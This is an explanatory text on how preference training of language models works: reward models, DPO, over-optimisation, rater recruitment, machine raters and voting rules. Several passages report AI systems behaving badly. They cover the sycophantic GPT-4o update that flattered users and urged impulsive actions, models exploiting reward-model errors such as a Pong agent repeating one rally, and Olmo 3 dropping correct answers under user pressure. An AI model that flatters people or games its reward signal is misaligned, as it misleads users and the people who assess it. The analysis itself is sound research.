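The loss for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. If 73 out of 100 raters choose answer A, the average loss is 0.69 when the two answers' scores are equal, 0.58 when A's score is 1 higher, and 0.67 when it is 2 higher. The loss is lowest at a gap of about 1, so training moves the scores toward that gap. Chess ratings are similar, in that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Only the difference matters, so a high score means that an answer is preferred to the alternatives, which may all be bad.

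In the fourth step, the developer looks for a model π that maximises

average r(x, y) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here π_base is the starting model, and π(y|x) is the probability that the new model, π, answers x with y. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)) over the new model's answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they differ more. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) use the penalty to discourage the model from giving the same kind of answer every time and to keep its answers similar to those on which the reward model was trained.

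The best possible solution has a simple form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side must be divided by its total over all answers to give probabilities. A larger β favours high-scoring answers more strongly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses β this way, but Rafailov and colleagues and many others write β where the objective here has 1/β, so in their papers a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

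Nobody can score every possible answer to a prompt, so developers approximate the solution with reinforcement learning.

### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

The table covers the prompt on which 73 percent of raters preferred A, so the scores differ by 1. It shows how often the trained model gives A, depending on β and on how often the starting model gave A, if A and B are the only possible answers.

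| β | A started at 50% | A started at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 98% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

If a model starts out equally likely to give answer A or B, β = 1 makes it give each answer as often as raters preferred it. With β = 4, it almost always gives the answer that a clear majority preferred, and the penalty does little to keep the other answer in use. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the best mixture at β = 4 reaches 0.831 on the objective, while a model that never gives B reaches 0.827.

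This exaggeration is useful when the majority is right, as in the jury theorem. It is much harder to defend when A is a rhyming birthday poem and B is one that doesn't rhyme, because the 27 percent who prefer B are not mistaken and would almost never get the kind of poem they like. The starting odds also matter. With β = 4, an answer that the starting model gave 1 percent of the time is still given less than half the time after training, even though most raters prefer it, so the text people wrote still limits how much raters can change the model.

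### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution to express an answer's score in terms of the trained model:

r(x, y) = (1/β) log(π*(y|x)/π_base(y|x)) + (1/β) log Z(x)

Z(x) is the total that turns the solution into probabilities. It would be impractical to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so it cancels. Write m(y) for the first term on the right, with the model in training in place of π*. The loss for a chosen answer c and a rejected answer d is then

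−log [1 / (1 + e^(−(m(c) − m(d))))]

An answer's score is now how much more likely training has made it. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by how wrong the model's current ordering is. The weight is 0.5 at the start, when both scores are zero. It falls to 0.27 if the chosen answer leads by 1 and rises to 0.73 if the rejected answer leads by 1. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

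In the paper that introduced DPO, tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters found that it did as well as RLHF or better at summarising posts and answering single questions. DPO is also simpler to run, because the model does not have to write new answers during training. The two methods have the same ideal solution only if the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly. They can also differ in practice, because RLHF scores new answers as the model changes, while DPO normally learns from a fixed set of answer pairs.

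*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) measured how strongly DPO amplifies a preference that has nothing to do with quality. The researchers added a signature to each answer in a public dataset and simulated 60 raters, most of whom favoured certain first names. In pairs that differed only in the name, answers signed with names associated with Black people won about two thirds of the votes. The starting model used such names 52 percent of the time. After DPO, a model with 0.5 billion parameters used them 99 percent of the time, and one with 8 billion parameters used them nearly as often. Because the votes were simulated, the result is evidence about the training method, not about real raters' prejudices.

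### From backflips to chatbots

The method first worked at scale on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which they preferred. The researchers used comparisons because people gave them more consistently than numerical scores. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour. It would be hard to write a scoring rule for backflips by hand. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of what the programs did, and the reward model scored the rest.

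Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts and released nearly 65,000 comparisons. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those written by the posts' authors 61 percent of the time. The figure was 43 percent for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the authors' summaries. This is strong evidence that the comparisons helped, but the two models did not receive equal human effort. Collecting the training data took thousands of rater hours, and the team could not put as much time into collecting better summaries for the other model to imitate.

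InstructGPT extended the method to general requests. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, which saves a lot of time. They trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The largest InstructGPT model beat GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons.

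Much of what raters valued was following the instruction, whereas GPT-3 had been trained to continue web text. The small model did not know more than GPT-3. Preference training even lowered scores on some standard language tests, although mixing in more pretraining text mostly prevented this.

The contractors agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons. Reward models trained on data from four fifths of the contractors predicted 69.6 percent of the remaining contractors' choices, slightly less than for the contractors they were trained on. People who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. The model had therefore learned more than the tastes of particular individuals. Ouyang and colleagues still describe it as aligned with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not with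 human values in general.

### Preferred, true, good for the person or endorsed

A comparison records only which answer a rater preferred at the time. It doesn't record whether the answer is true, whether it leaves the person better off, or whether the person would endorse it on reflection, meaning they would still choose it after learning the relevant facts and having time to think.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about his plan to put his savings into a café, and his budget leaves out the rent. One answer praises his courage and the other points out the missing rent. He might prefer the praise that evening, but the second answer is more accurate and probably better for him, and he would likely endorse it a year later. Other answers can also have some of these qualities without the rest. A list of survival statistics may be accurate but not help someone who has just been diagnosed and asked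 only what to pack for hospital. A daily reminder to stop smoking might benefit a smoker who has thought carefully about it and does not want a chatbot to nag him.

Raters tend to prefer accurate answers when they can check them. Stiennon and colleagues took accurate summaries and swapped the people's roles, so that a summary might say the wrong person had ended a relationship. Their larger reward model scored the original higher 97 percent of the time. InstructGPT models invented information in 21 percent of answers that should have used only the text supplied, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

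Raters have more trouble checking an answer when they don't have the facts in front of them. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, most InstructGPT models did better than GPT-3. But the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which raters had preferred to the largest GPT-3, was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

The developer's instructions also affect what raters prefer. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when judging answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The raters also had to guess what users had meant by their prompts.

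### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Asking users avoids that guesswork, but users can enjoy flattery. An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it markedly more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

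The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that users' feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20 percent, the candid answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. With β = 4 and equal starting odds, the model gives the candid answer 83 percent of the time. If the main signal's weight drops to 60 percent and both signals' scores stay the same, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points and the model gives the candid answer only 31 percent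 of the time.

OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy before the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update. That reaction had the same weakness as the thumbs signal, because both measured whether people liked the answers.

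This account is good evidence that flattery can pass tests based on approval. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs signal caused the problem, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, gave no measurements of their separate effects, and called its explanation an early assessment.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is closer to endorsement on reflection but not the same, since a person can remain satisfied for years with a chatbot that never tells him he is wrong. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measured results are good. These changes may be more useful than a better approval signal because they allow someone to overrule the signal.

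Collecting more votes would not solve the problem. Ferrara and colleagues proved that, in their extension of the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons can show how much more one rater favours a trait than another does, but not how much all raters favour it in common. If every rater likes flattery equally, the votes look the same as they would if flattering answers were better. Their method, BA-DPO, therefore requires the developer to name the trait. It estimates how far each rater leans towards that trait and gives a vote less weight when the lean helps to explain the vote. In the experiment with signatures, this removed between 81 and 95 percent of the shift that ordinary DPO caused. By default, the trained model shows the trait about as often as the starting model did, and a developer who wants a different rate has to choose it by their own judgement.

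### When a higher score means a worse answer

An over-optimised model gives answers that the reward model scores highly but that the raters themselves would reject. This differs from flattery, which may be exactly what raters like.

In one of Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the reward model for the video game Pong learned only from clips collected at the start of training. The program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helped prevent this, because people could rate odd strategies lower as they appeared.

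Stiennon and colleagues trained summarising models with weaker and weaker penalties for drifting from the starting model. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, although the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with raters' preferences.

Measuring this with people is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used one reward model, called the gold model, in place of human raters and trained others to predict its choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that the true gain, as the gold model measured it, followed

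gain = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The gain is highest at d = e^(a/b − 1). By the time the model has drifted about 2.7 times that far, the formula puts the gain back at zero.

In the same experiments, the KL penalty raised the reward model's score at a given distance from the starting model but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty can therefore keep a model from drifting too far, but it did not make a given amount of drift more beneficial.

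DPO has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fitted DPO and similar methods when quality was measured by GPT-4's preferences.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a model can safely drift for a given amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

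√min(log M, K)

The developer wastes information from the comparisons if K is much smaller than log M, and risks letting the model exploit the reward model's errors if K is much larger. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which doubles the drift that the data can support but raises the gain by only about 41 percent. Similarly, the best item in a random sample of a million is usually not much better than the best in a sample of a thousand.

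They tested this by training models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The formula fitted the results closely and still held when the team added random noise to the choices. But the experiment treated the large model's scores as the truth, so it shows how more data reduces errors in predicting raters, not how to correct a bias that raters share. Aouad and colleagues also cite research in which combining several reward models, or lowering uncertain scores, reduced over-optimisation.

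### Longer answers

A model can go wrong about length in both of these ways. Raters often favour longer answers, sometimes for good reasons, and a reward model may exaggerate that preference. Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to make small improvements to summaries, then looked at the edits that also made them shorter. People preferred the improved version 76 percent of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63 percent of the time. Length did not explain most of the training's benefit, however. After the team adjusted for length, raters still preferred the larger model's summaries to the original authors' about 65 percent of the time.

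Ferrara and colleagues studied answer length using votes from 227 real raters. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won about 73 percent of the time. DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens on average and the larger model's from 310 to 378. BA-DPO removed about half of the increase. Nobody knows how much of the increase should be removed, since some questions need a longer answer.

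An older remedy, R-DPO, adds a penalty for length. It removed 77 to 89 percent of the increase, but the models then tended to favour the shorter answer even when raters preferred the longer one. At the penalty strength its designers recommended, the smaller model's answers shrank to 138 tokens and used more headings, bullet points and other formatting, which raters also liked. SamPO, another correction for length, produced slightly longer answers than ordinary DPO.

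Correcting for length may also fail to prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length penalty changed the balance between drift and quality but did not stop quality from falling as training continued, and may have made the fall worse. Smaller models relied more on length than larger ones, perhaps because length is one of the easiest differences between two answers to learn.

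## Raters: whose judgements are collected, and about what

Preference training uses judgements from far fewer people than wrote the text in a training corpus, and for some recent models it uses no human judgements. How well human judgements represent people at large depends on who the raters are and which answers they see.

### Who can judge an answer

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her father should stop taking his blood thinner before having a tooth pulled. A contractor working from written rules can check that the answer is clear and tells her to ask the dentist. A pharmacist can check whether the advice is right. The woman knows whether it answered her question, although she may not notice a dangerous error. A survey of several thousand people would show how many want a blunt answer and how many want reassurance. Another language model could apply the contractor's rules to 100,000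 such answers overnight, but any errors it learned in training could affect its ratings.

Developers have used all of these kinds of rater, and some of the raters did not know their judgements were being used. According to *Decoding Alignment*, Anthropic first trained its early reward models on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, with readers' votes as a signal of preference. Those votes were public, like most text in a corpus, but the readers had cast them to help one another, not to train a model.

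### What developers disclose about raters

*Decoding Alignment* searched the published documents of six model families from five companies for answers to ten questions, including how each company hired its raters and how many comparisons it collected. The most detailed answers come from 2022 and 2023.

OpenAI and Anthropic recruited raters differently. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after testing whether they agreed with its researchers, and it published the guidelines it gave them. Three quarters of the contractors were under 35. Anthropic mainly chose the most prolific qualified American workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. It did not screen them for agreement, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping for more varied data. In a separate task, it asked workers to provoke the model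 into harmful replies and pick the more harmful of two replies.

Screening workers for agreement with the researchers makes the data more consistent, but the researchers then hear mostly from people who share their judgement. Hiring more people the same way would not change that. Loose instructions allow more points of view, but if two workers choose differently, researchers can't tell from the data whether the workers disagreed about the answers or about what "harmless" means.

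Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, with raters writing their own prompts and judging helpfulness and safety separately. It did not say how many raters it used or who they were. Google's report on its first Gemma models says little more than that the company collected pairs of preferences from human raters. Alibaba listed the criteria for labelling Qwen 2.5's data, such as truthfulness and conciseness, but said nothing about the people applying them. By 2025, the documents for OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models did not explain whether or how human judgements entered training. The survey was last updated in September 2025, so it does not cover later models.

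### Answers that raters never see

Even a perfectly representative group of raters can choose only among the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. The researchers, most of them at Meta, had the polling company YouGov recruit 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with each country's sample nationally representative by age, gender, education and region.

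Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose one of four answers to each. One was the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers had prepared the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

The analysis used two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression, which emphasises personal autonomy. About 70 percent of the prompts concerned these scales. A choice scored 1 if it was at the secular or self-expression end, 0.5 if it was balanced and 0 if it was at the other end. A person's position was the average of their scores.

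The team then had 21 models answer the same prompts in their own words, and used GPT-4o to judge which side of the balanced answer each one fell on. In every country, people were spread widely around the middle of both scales, but the models' English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive. Only 41 percent of people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both scales.

Someone can count as a mismatch and still like most of what the models wrote, so this figure does not mean that people would reject 59 percent of the models' answers. For example, if the lowest model score was 0.6 on both scales, someone who averaged 0.8 on one and 0.55 on the other would be a mismatch. Each person saw only about 14 of the relevant prompts, so part of the spread between people is chance. The main analysis left out every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama answer, which may make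 people seem further from the models than they are. Still, these problems would not easily explain why all 21 models were on the same side of the average participant. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, but in Hindi some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

### Showing raters answers that differ

Developers usually produce the answers that raters compare by sampling independently from one or more models. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers this way, the set included a traditional answer 15 percent of the time, on average across models. If every answer is equally likely to be traditional, each has about a 4 percent chance, and a rater would have to read 23 answers to have a 60 percent chance of finding a traditional one.

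In one of the paper's examples, a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If every answer in the set is secular, a religious rater can only choose between, say, advice to rest and advice to talk to a friend. Collecting more comparisons like this would give the reward model no information about the preference for a religious reply.

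The team proposes negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. In practice, they asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". A traditional answer then appeared in 60 percent of sets. The share of sets with an answer reflecting survival values rose from 30 to 53 percent, so almost half still lacked one.

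To see whether this improved training, the team used prompts from PRISM, a 2024 dataset by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues that recorded 1,500 people's choices among answers from 21 models. It was the most diverse open collection of its kind. The team trained Llama models to favour each end of the two scales, using three sets of answers to the same prompts. Models trained on deliberately different answers from a single model expressed the intended value more strongly than untrained ones in roughly 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. Models trained on independent samples from one model, or on PRISM's original answers from 21 models, did so only about as often as expected by chance.

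This is strong evidence that the choice of answers limits what preference training can teach. It is weaker evidence about learning from people, because GPT-4o made all the choices in these experiments and graded the results. The method also relies on a model's idea of what a religious or cautious person would want to read, which may be a stereotype.

The team then collected judgements for a public dataset, Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. The annotators include a group of 2,215 balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they are not the survey's nationally representative sample. The table compares Community Alignment with PRISM and a dataset Anthropic released in 2022, using figures from Zhang and colleagues.

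| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Average per rater | Not in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH (2022) | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 | 0% |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 | 1% |
| Community Alignment (2026) | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 | 66% |

The average rater supplied nearly 1 percent of Anthropic's comparisons but only 0.03 percent of Community Alignment's, so one person's habits affect the newer dataset much less. For 2,582 of Community Alignment's prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers. In the two older datasets, only one person judged each prompt, so nobody can tell how much another rater would have disagreed.

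### Which differences between raters matter

A developer who can afford only a few hundred raters has to decide which of their characteristics to balance, and age may deserve more attention than it gets. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models for the HUMAINE project, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three exchanges, they picked an overall winner and judged the models on four narrower qualities.

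A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral, a model from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it fell from second among the younger group to tenth among the older. By this measure, InstructGPT's young contractors were unbalanced on age, the characteristic that matters most. However, older and younger people may have chosen different topics, which could explain some of the gap.

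When participants compared models on trust, ethics and safety, 65 percent of comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10 percent when they chose an overall winner, perhaps because most conversations gave neither model an opportunity to behave badly. If so, everyday users' votes are a poor way to judge safety, and developers need raters who deliberately look for problems. HUMAINE ranks finished models and does not train them. Its researchers work for Prolific, the company that recruited the participants, so they have a commercial interest in careful sampling.

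Other researchers have questioned whether recruiting more people from a neglected group is enough. For *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), Lai, Urbinati and colleagues had four small models rate how hateful or offensive online messages were. For each model, they then identified the quarter of one dataset's human raters whose pattern of ratings was closest to the model's. The largest group they examined was 169 men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. If the models were equally close to every group, about 42 of these men would be in the closest quarter. When the team profiled the models on three other datasets, the number was consistently about 36, the lowest share of any group.

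Lai and colleagues conclude that adding raters from a group will not by itself bring models closer to that group's judgements. The experiment can't establish this, because nobody trained these models on the ratings. The gap is also only about six people, and it was not consistent when the team profiled the models on the dataset that supplied the raters. The number in the closest quarter then ranged from 22 to 46, depending on the model.

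The team suspects that the bias comes from pretraining text. If so, better raters could correct only part of it. The Community Alignment experiments give some reason for optimism, at least about broad values, because the models could write traditional answers when asked, even though they did not by default.

### Pay and conditions

The ten questions in *Decoding Alignment* do not cover pay, but the survey cites press reports from 2023 and 2024 about companies outsourcing rating work, mainly to poorer countries. It criticises developers for leaving these workers out of their recent documents.

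Research projects are more open about pay. Community Alignment's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. HUMAINE paid £9 an hour, less than half the lowest of those rates. Neither figure is good evidence of what commercial developers pay through vendors. An hourly rate also doesn't show how regular the work is or how much disturbing text it involves. Anthropic's early workers, for example, had to read the harmful replies they provoked.

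Even so, these rates help to explain the appeal of machine raters. If a comparison takes five minutes, it would cost between $2.33 and $7.50 at Community Alignment's rates. Collecting 260,000 comparisons, about as many as Olmo 3's chat model used, would cost roughly $0.6 million to $2 million, a large sum compared with the estimated $2.75 million for training the larger reasoning model.

### Models in place of raters

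The best-known method of replacing raters is Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. People write a list of principles, and a model uses them to revise answers and choose the better of two answers. The developer then trains on those choices much as it would on human choices. According to *Decoding Alignment*, Anthropic's principles drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encouraged the model to consider non-Western perspectives.

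Outsiders can read a list of principles far more easily than they can infer values from 100,000 comparisons. But a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" still needs interpretation. If a woman asks how to leave home without her husband finding out, one judge may think she wants help deceiving him, and another that she wants help escaping abuse. Several human raters might disagree, and the data could record that. A single model will often choose the same answer every time, so its interpretation can look like a settled rule.

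For about half of the preference pairs that trained Olmo 3's chat model, no person or machine judged the answers. For these 125,000 pairs, the team counted a large Qwen model's answer as better than a small one's, as it did for the reasoning models. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models. The last 10,000 came from longer conversations that models had extended or invented.

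Early versions of the GPT-judged pairs did not improve the model, probably because nearly all the answers were good. Ettinger and colleagues therefore included answers from weaker models in each set and used the worst answer as the rejected one. Both the GPT judge and the rule about model size favoured longer answers, so for chat and longer conversations the team kept only pairs in which the two answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens.

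Ettinger and colleagues describe no step in which a person compared the two answers in a pair. People only wrote some prompts and helped choose between finished versions of the model. In the later reinforcement learning stage, the large Qwen model that had supplied many of the preferred answers also scored the trained model's replies in open-ended chat.

Ranking answers by which model wrote them can teach traits that nobody chose. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo 3's smaller chat model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then told it that it was wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time before preference training and 32 percent afterwards.

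The pairs contained no obvious examples of this behaviour. A search found only 11 conversations in which the user corrected a fact, and none showed a model abandoning a correct answer. But the large Qwen model gave in to pressure 22.5 times as often as the small one. Because the large model's answers always won, training apparently favoured many subtle features of its writing, which also made the trained model more likely to give in. Training on only the rule-made pairs raised the rate to 35 percent, and reversing which answer won lowered it to 0.6 percent. The GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full dataset's increase, perhaps because the winning answers came from many models.

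A person checking the pairs one at a time would probably have found nothing wrong. Testing the trained model under pressure would have revealed the problem, so human judgement may be more useful in that testing than in labelling every pair. Other developers can also inherit the choice of rule by reusing the pairs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training a different model on the rule-made pairs from Olmo 3's reasoning models. Blank and colleagues tested different pairs, so these may not have the same effect.

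### How much human rating remains

Human choices are probably a minority of the preference data at most large developers in 2026, and some open models use none directly, though developers disclose too little for a precise estimate. People judged none of the roughly 460,000 pairs in Olmo 3's two main preference datasets. Meta reported that models generated most of its training data for Llama 3, though it still collected human comparisons and had annotators edit some of the winning answers. Anthropic and OpenAI also still report using people.

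Counting comparisons may understate people's influence, because a few thousand human judgements can be used to train or check a model that makes millions more. GPT-4.1 probably learned from OpenAI's raters, so some of their preferences may have reached Olmo 3 indirectly, though this does not make the judgements any broader.

### How broad the judgements are

Even the best public data come from a limited group of people. Community Alignment's five countries have about a quarter of the world's population, but none is in Africa. In India, the survey left out people who read neither Hindi nor English. Developers also don't have to train on a broad dataset just because it has been published.

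A broad group of raters matters more for questions that no expert can settle. A pharmacist can settle the question about the blood thinner, but no expert can decide whether a grieving person should want a prayer, and a narrow group of raters would impose its taste on everyone else. Many requests combine both kinds of question. A parent who asks how to tell a child that her grandmother is dying needs to know what children of that age understand, which a psychologist can judge. The parent may also want an answer that fits the family's beliefs about death, which the psychologist may not share.

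## Aggregation: how conflicting judgements become one score

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether she should let her son give up the piano. Answer A tells her to let him stop. Answer B gives the reasons on each side and leaves the decision to her. Of 100 raters, 55 prefer A and 45 prefer B. A reward model has to give each answer a single score, so training has to combine these conflicting judgements, and its method of combining them amounts to a voting rule.

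### Error and difference in values

A disagreement comes from error if it would disappear once every rater understood the question, knew the relevant facts and had time to check them. Otherwise it comes from a difference in values. If 55 raters think a bridge opened in 1932 and 45 think it opened in 1923, at least 45 of them are wrong. The raters who disagree about the piano may all be well informed, but some want advice and others think a chatbot should not make a family's decisions.

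Halpern and colleagues point out that RLHF normally treats conflicting choices as noise around a judgement that everyone shares. The data often can't show whether this is right. If 55 percent of choices favour answer A, each rater might pick A 55 percent of the time, or 55 percent of raters might always pick A while the rest never do. These cases look the same if each person judges the pair only once. Asking the same people again would reveal the noise, because their choices would change. But people can also repeat a mistake consistently, so a developer would also need to give them the relevant facts and see whether the split narrows.

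Raters may also disagree because of what *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls hidden context, meaning anything that affects a choice but is missing from the training data. For example, two people with the same values might choose differently if one is told to judge helpfulness and the other harmlessness.

### Why Bradley-Terry training is a Borda count

If we add answer C, a clumsier paraphrase of B, the 55 raters who want advice rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

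| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

B has the highest average, although most raters prefer A to B. Ranking options by their average win rate is called the Borda count, after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in eighteenth-century France. For an answer y, the Borda score is

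Borda(y) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

where z is an answer drawn at random from those that raters compare. A theorem connects this rule to the Bradley-Terry loss, which training uses to fit scores to raters' choices. Suppose the developer knows the true share of raters who prefer each answer in every pair, and the reward model can give each answer any score, independently of the others. Then the scores that minimise the loss rank the answers in exactly the order of their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof:

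1. Write σ(t) for 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), so that the reward model predicts that y beats z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)). Raising r(y) slightly changes the loss in proportion to the average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y preferred to z).
2. At the minimum, this average must be zero for every answer. Each answer's average predicted win rate therefore equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda score.
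3. The average predicted win rate rises whenever r(y) rises, and the same function turns scores into win rates for all the answers. A higher Borda score therefore always goes with a higher reward.

In the piano example, the best-fitting scores are 0 for A, about 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. With these scores, the reward model predicts that 63 percent of raters will prefer B to A, when only 45 percent do. The error arises because the same scores must also fit the comparison between B and C, in which every rater preferred B. If the starting model gave the three answers equally often, training with β = 4 (β sets how strongly training favours high scores) would make it give B 89 percent of the time and A 11 percent.

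In 1929, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo found the equation in step 2 while working out how to score tournaments. It works reasonably well for ranking chess players who have all played one another, but raters can vote tactically. If the 55 who want advice claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 45 percent, C's would be 50, and A would win with 55. *Distributional Preference Learning* identifies this incentive to misreport as a weakness of RLHF. A contractor who judges a few unfamiliar prompts is unlikely to exploit it, but an organised group of users rating answers on a political topic might.

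### Near-copies

Without C, A would win by 55 to 45, and the same training would make the model give A 69 percent of the time. Nobody thinks C is the best answer, and it offers the parent nothing that B doesn't. C changes the result only because B beats it easily.

A near-copy can also change which of two other answers ranks higher. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer Y to X, 80 percent prefer X to Z and 65 percent prefer Y to Z. Y leads with an average of 62.5 percent, against 60 for X. If we add a second version of Z that raters like exactly as much as the first, X overtakes Y, by 66.7 percent to 63.3, because X does better against Z than Y does, and Z now counts twice.

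This problem is especially likely with language models, which can phrase one answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues note that the number of versions raters see depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the answers, as well as on what people like. Developers can merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed weighting each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer. The two versions of Z would then share one answer's weight, and Y would stay ahead. But their proof assumes that raters are almost indifferent between nearly identical answers. In the piano example, every rater prefers B to C, so B would still beat A even if B and C shared a weight. The developer must also choose how to measure closeness. A measure based on wording might treat "stop taking the tablets" and "don't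 stop taking the tablets" as near-copies.

### Taking the majority first

Many developers reduce each set of votes to a single label that records only which answer most raters preferred, then train the reward model on those labels. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of head-to-head contests they win. In the piano example, A beats both other answers, B beats only C, and C beats neither, so A comes first. Reducing the votes to single labels therefore reverses the outcome, even though it looks like routine data cleaning.

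Whether this is an improvement depends on why the raters split. Copeland uses only the majority result in each pairing, so a 51 percent win counts as much as a unanimous one. Here it picks the answer that 45 raters like least, although B is nobody's last choice. Near-copies can change Copeland's result too. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three tie with one win each. Adding a slightly worse copy of C gives B and C two wins each, while A still has one.

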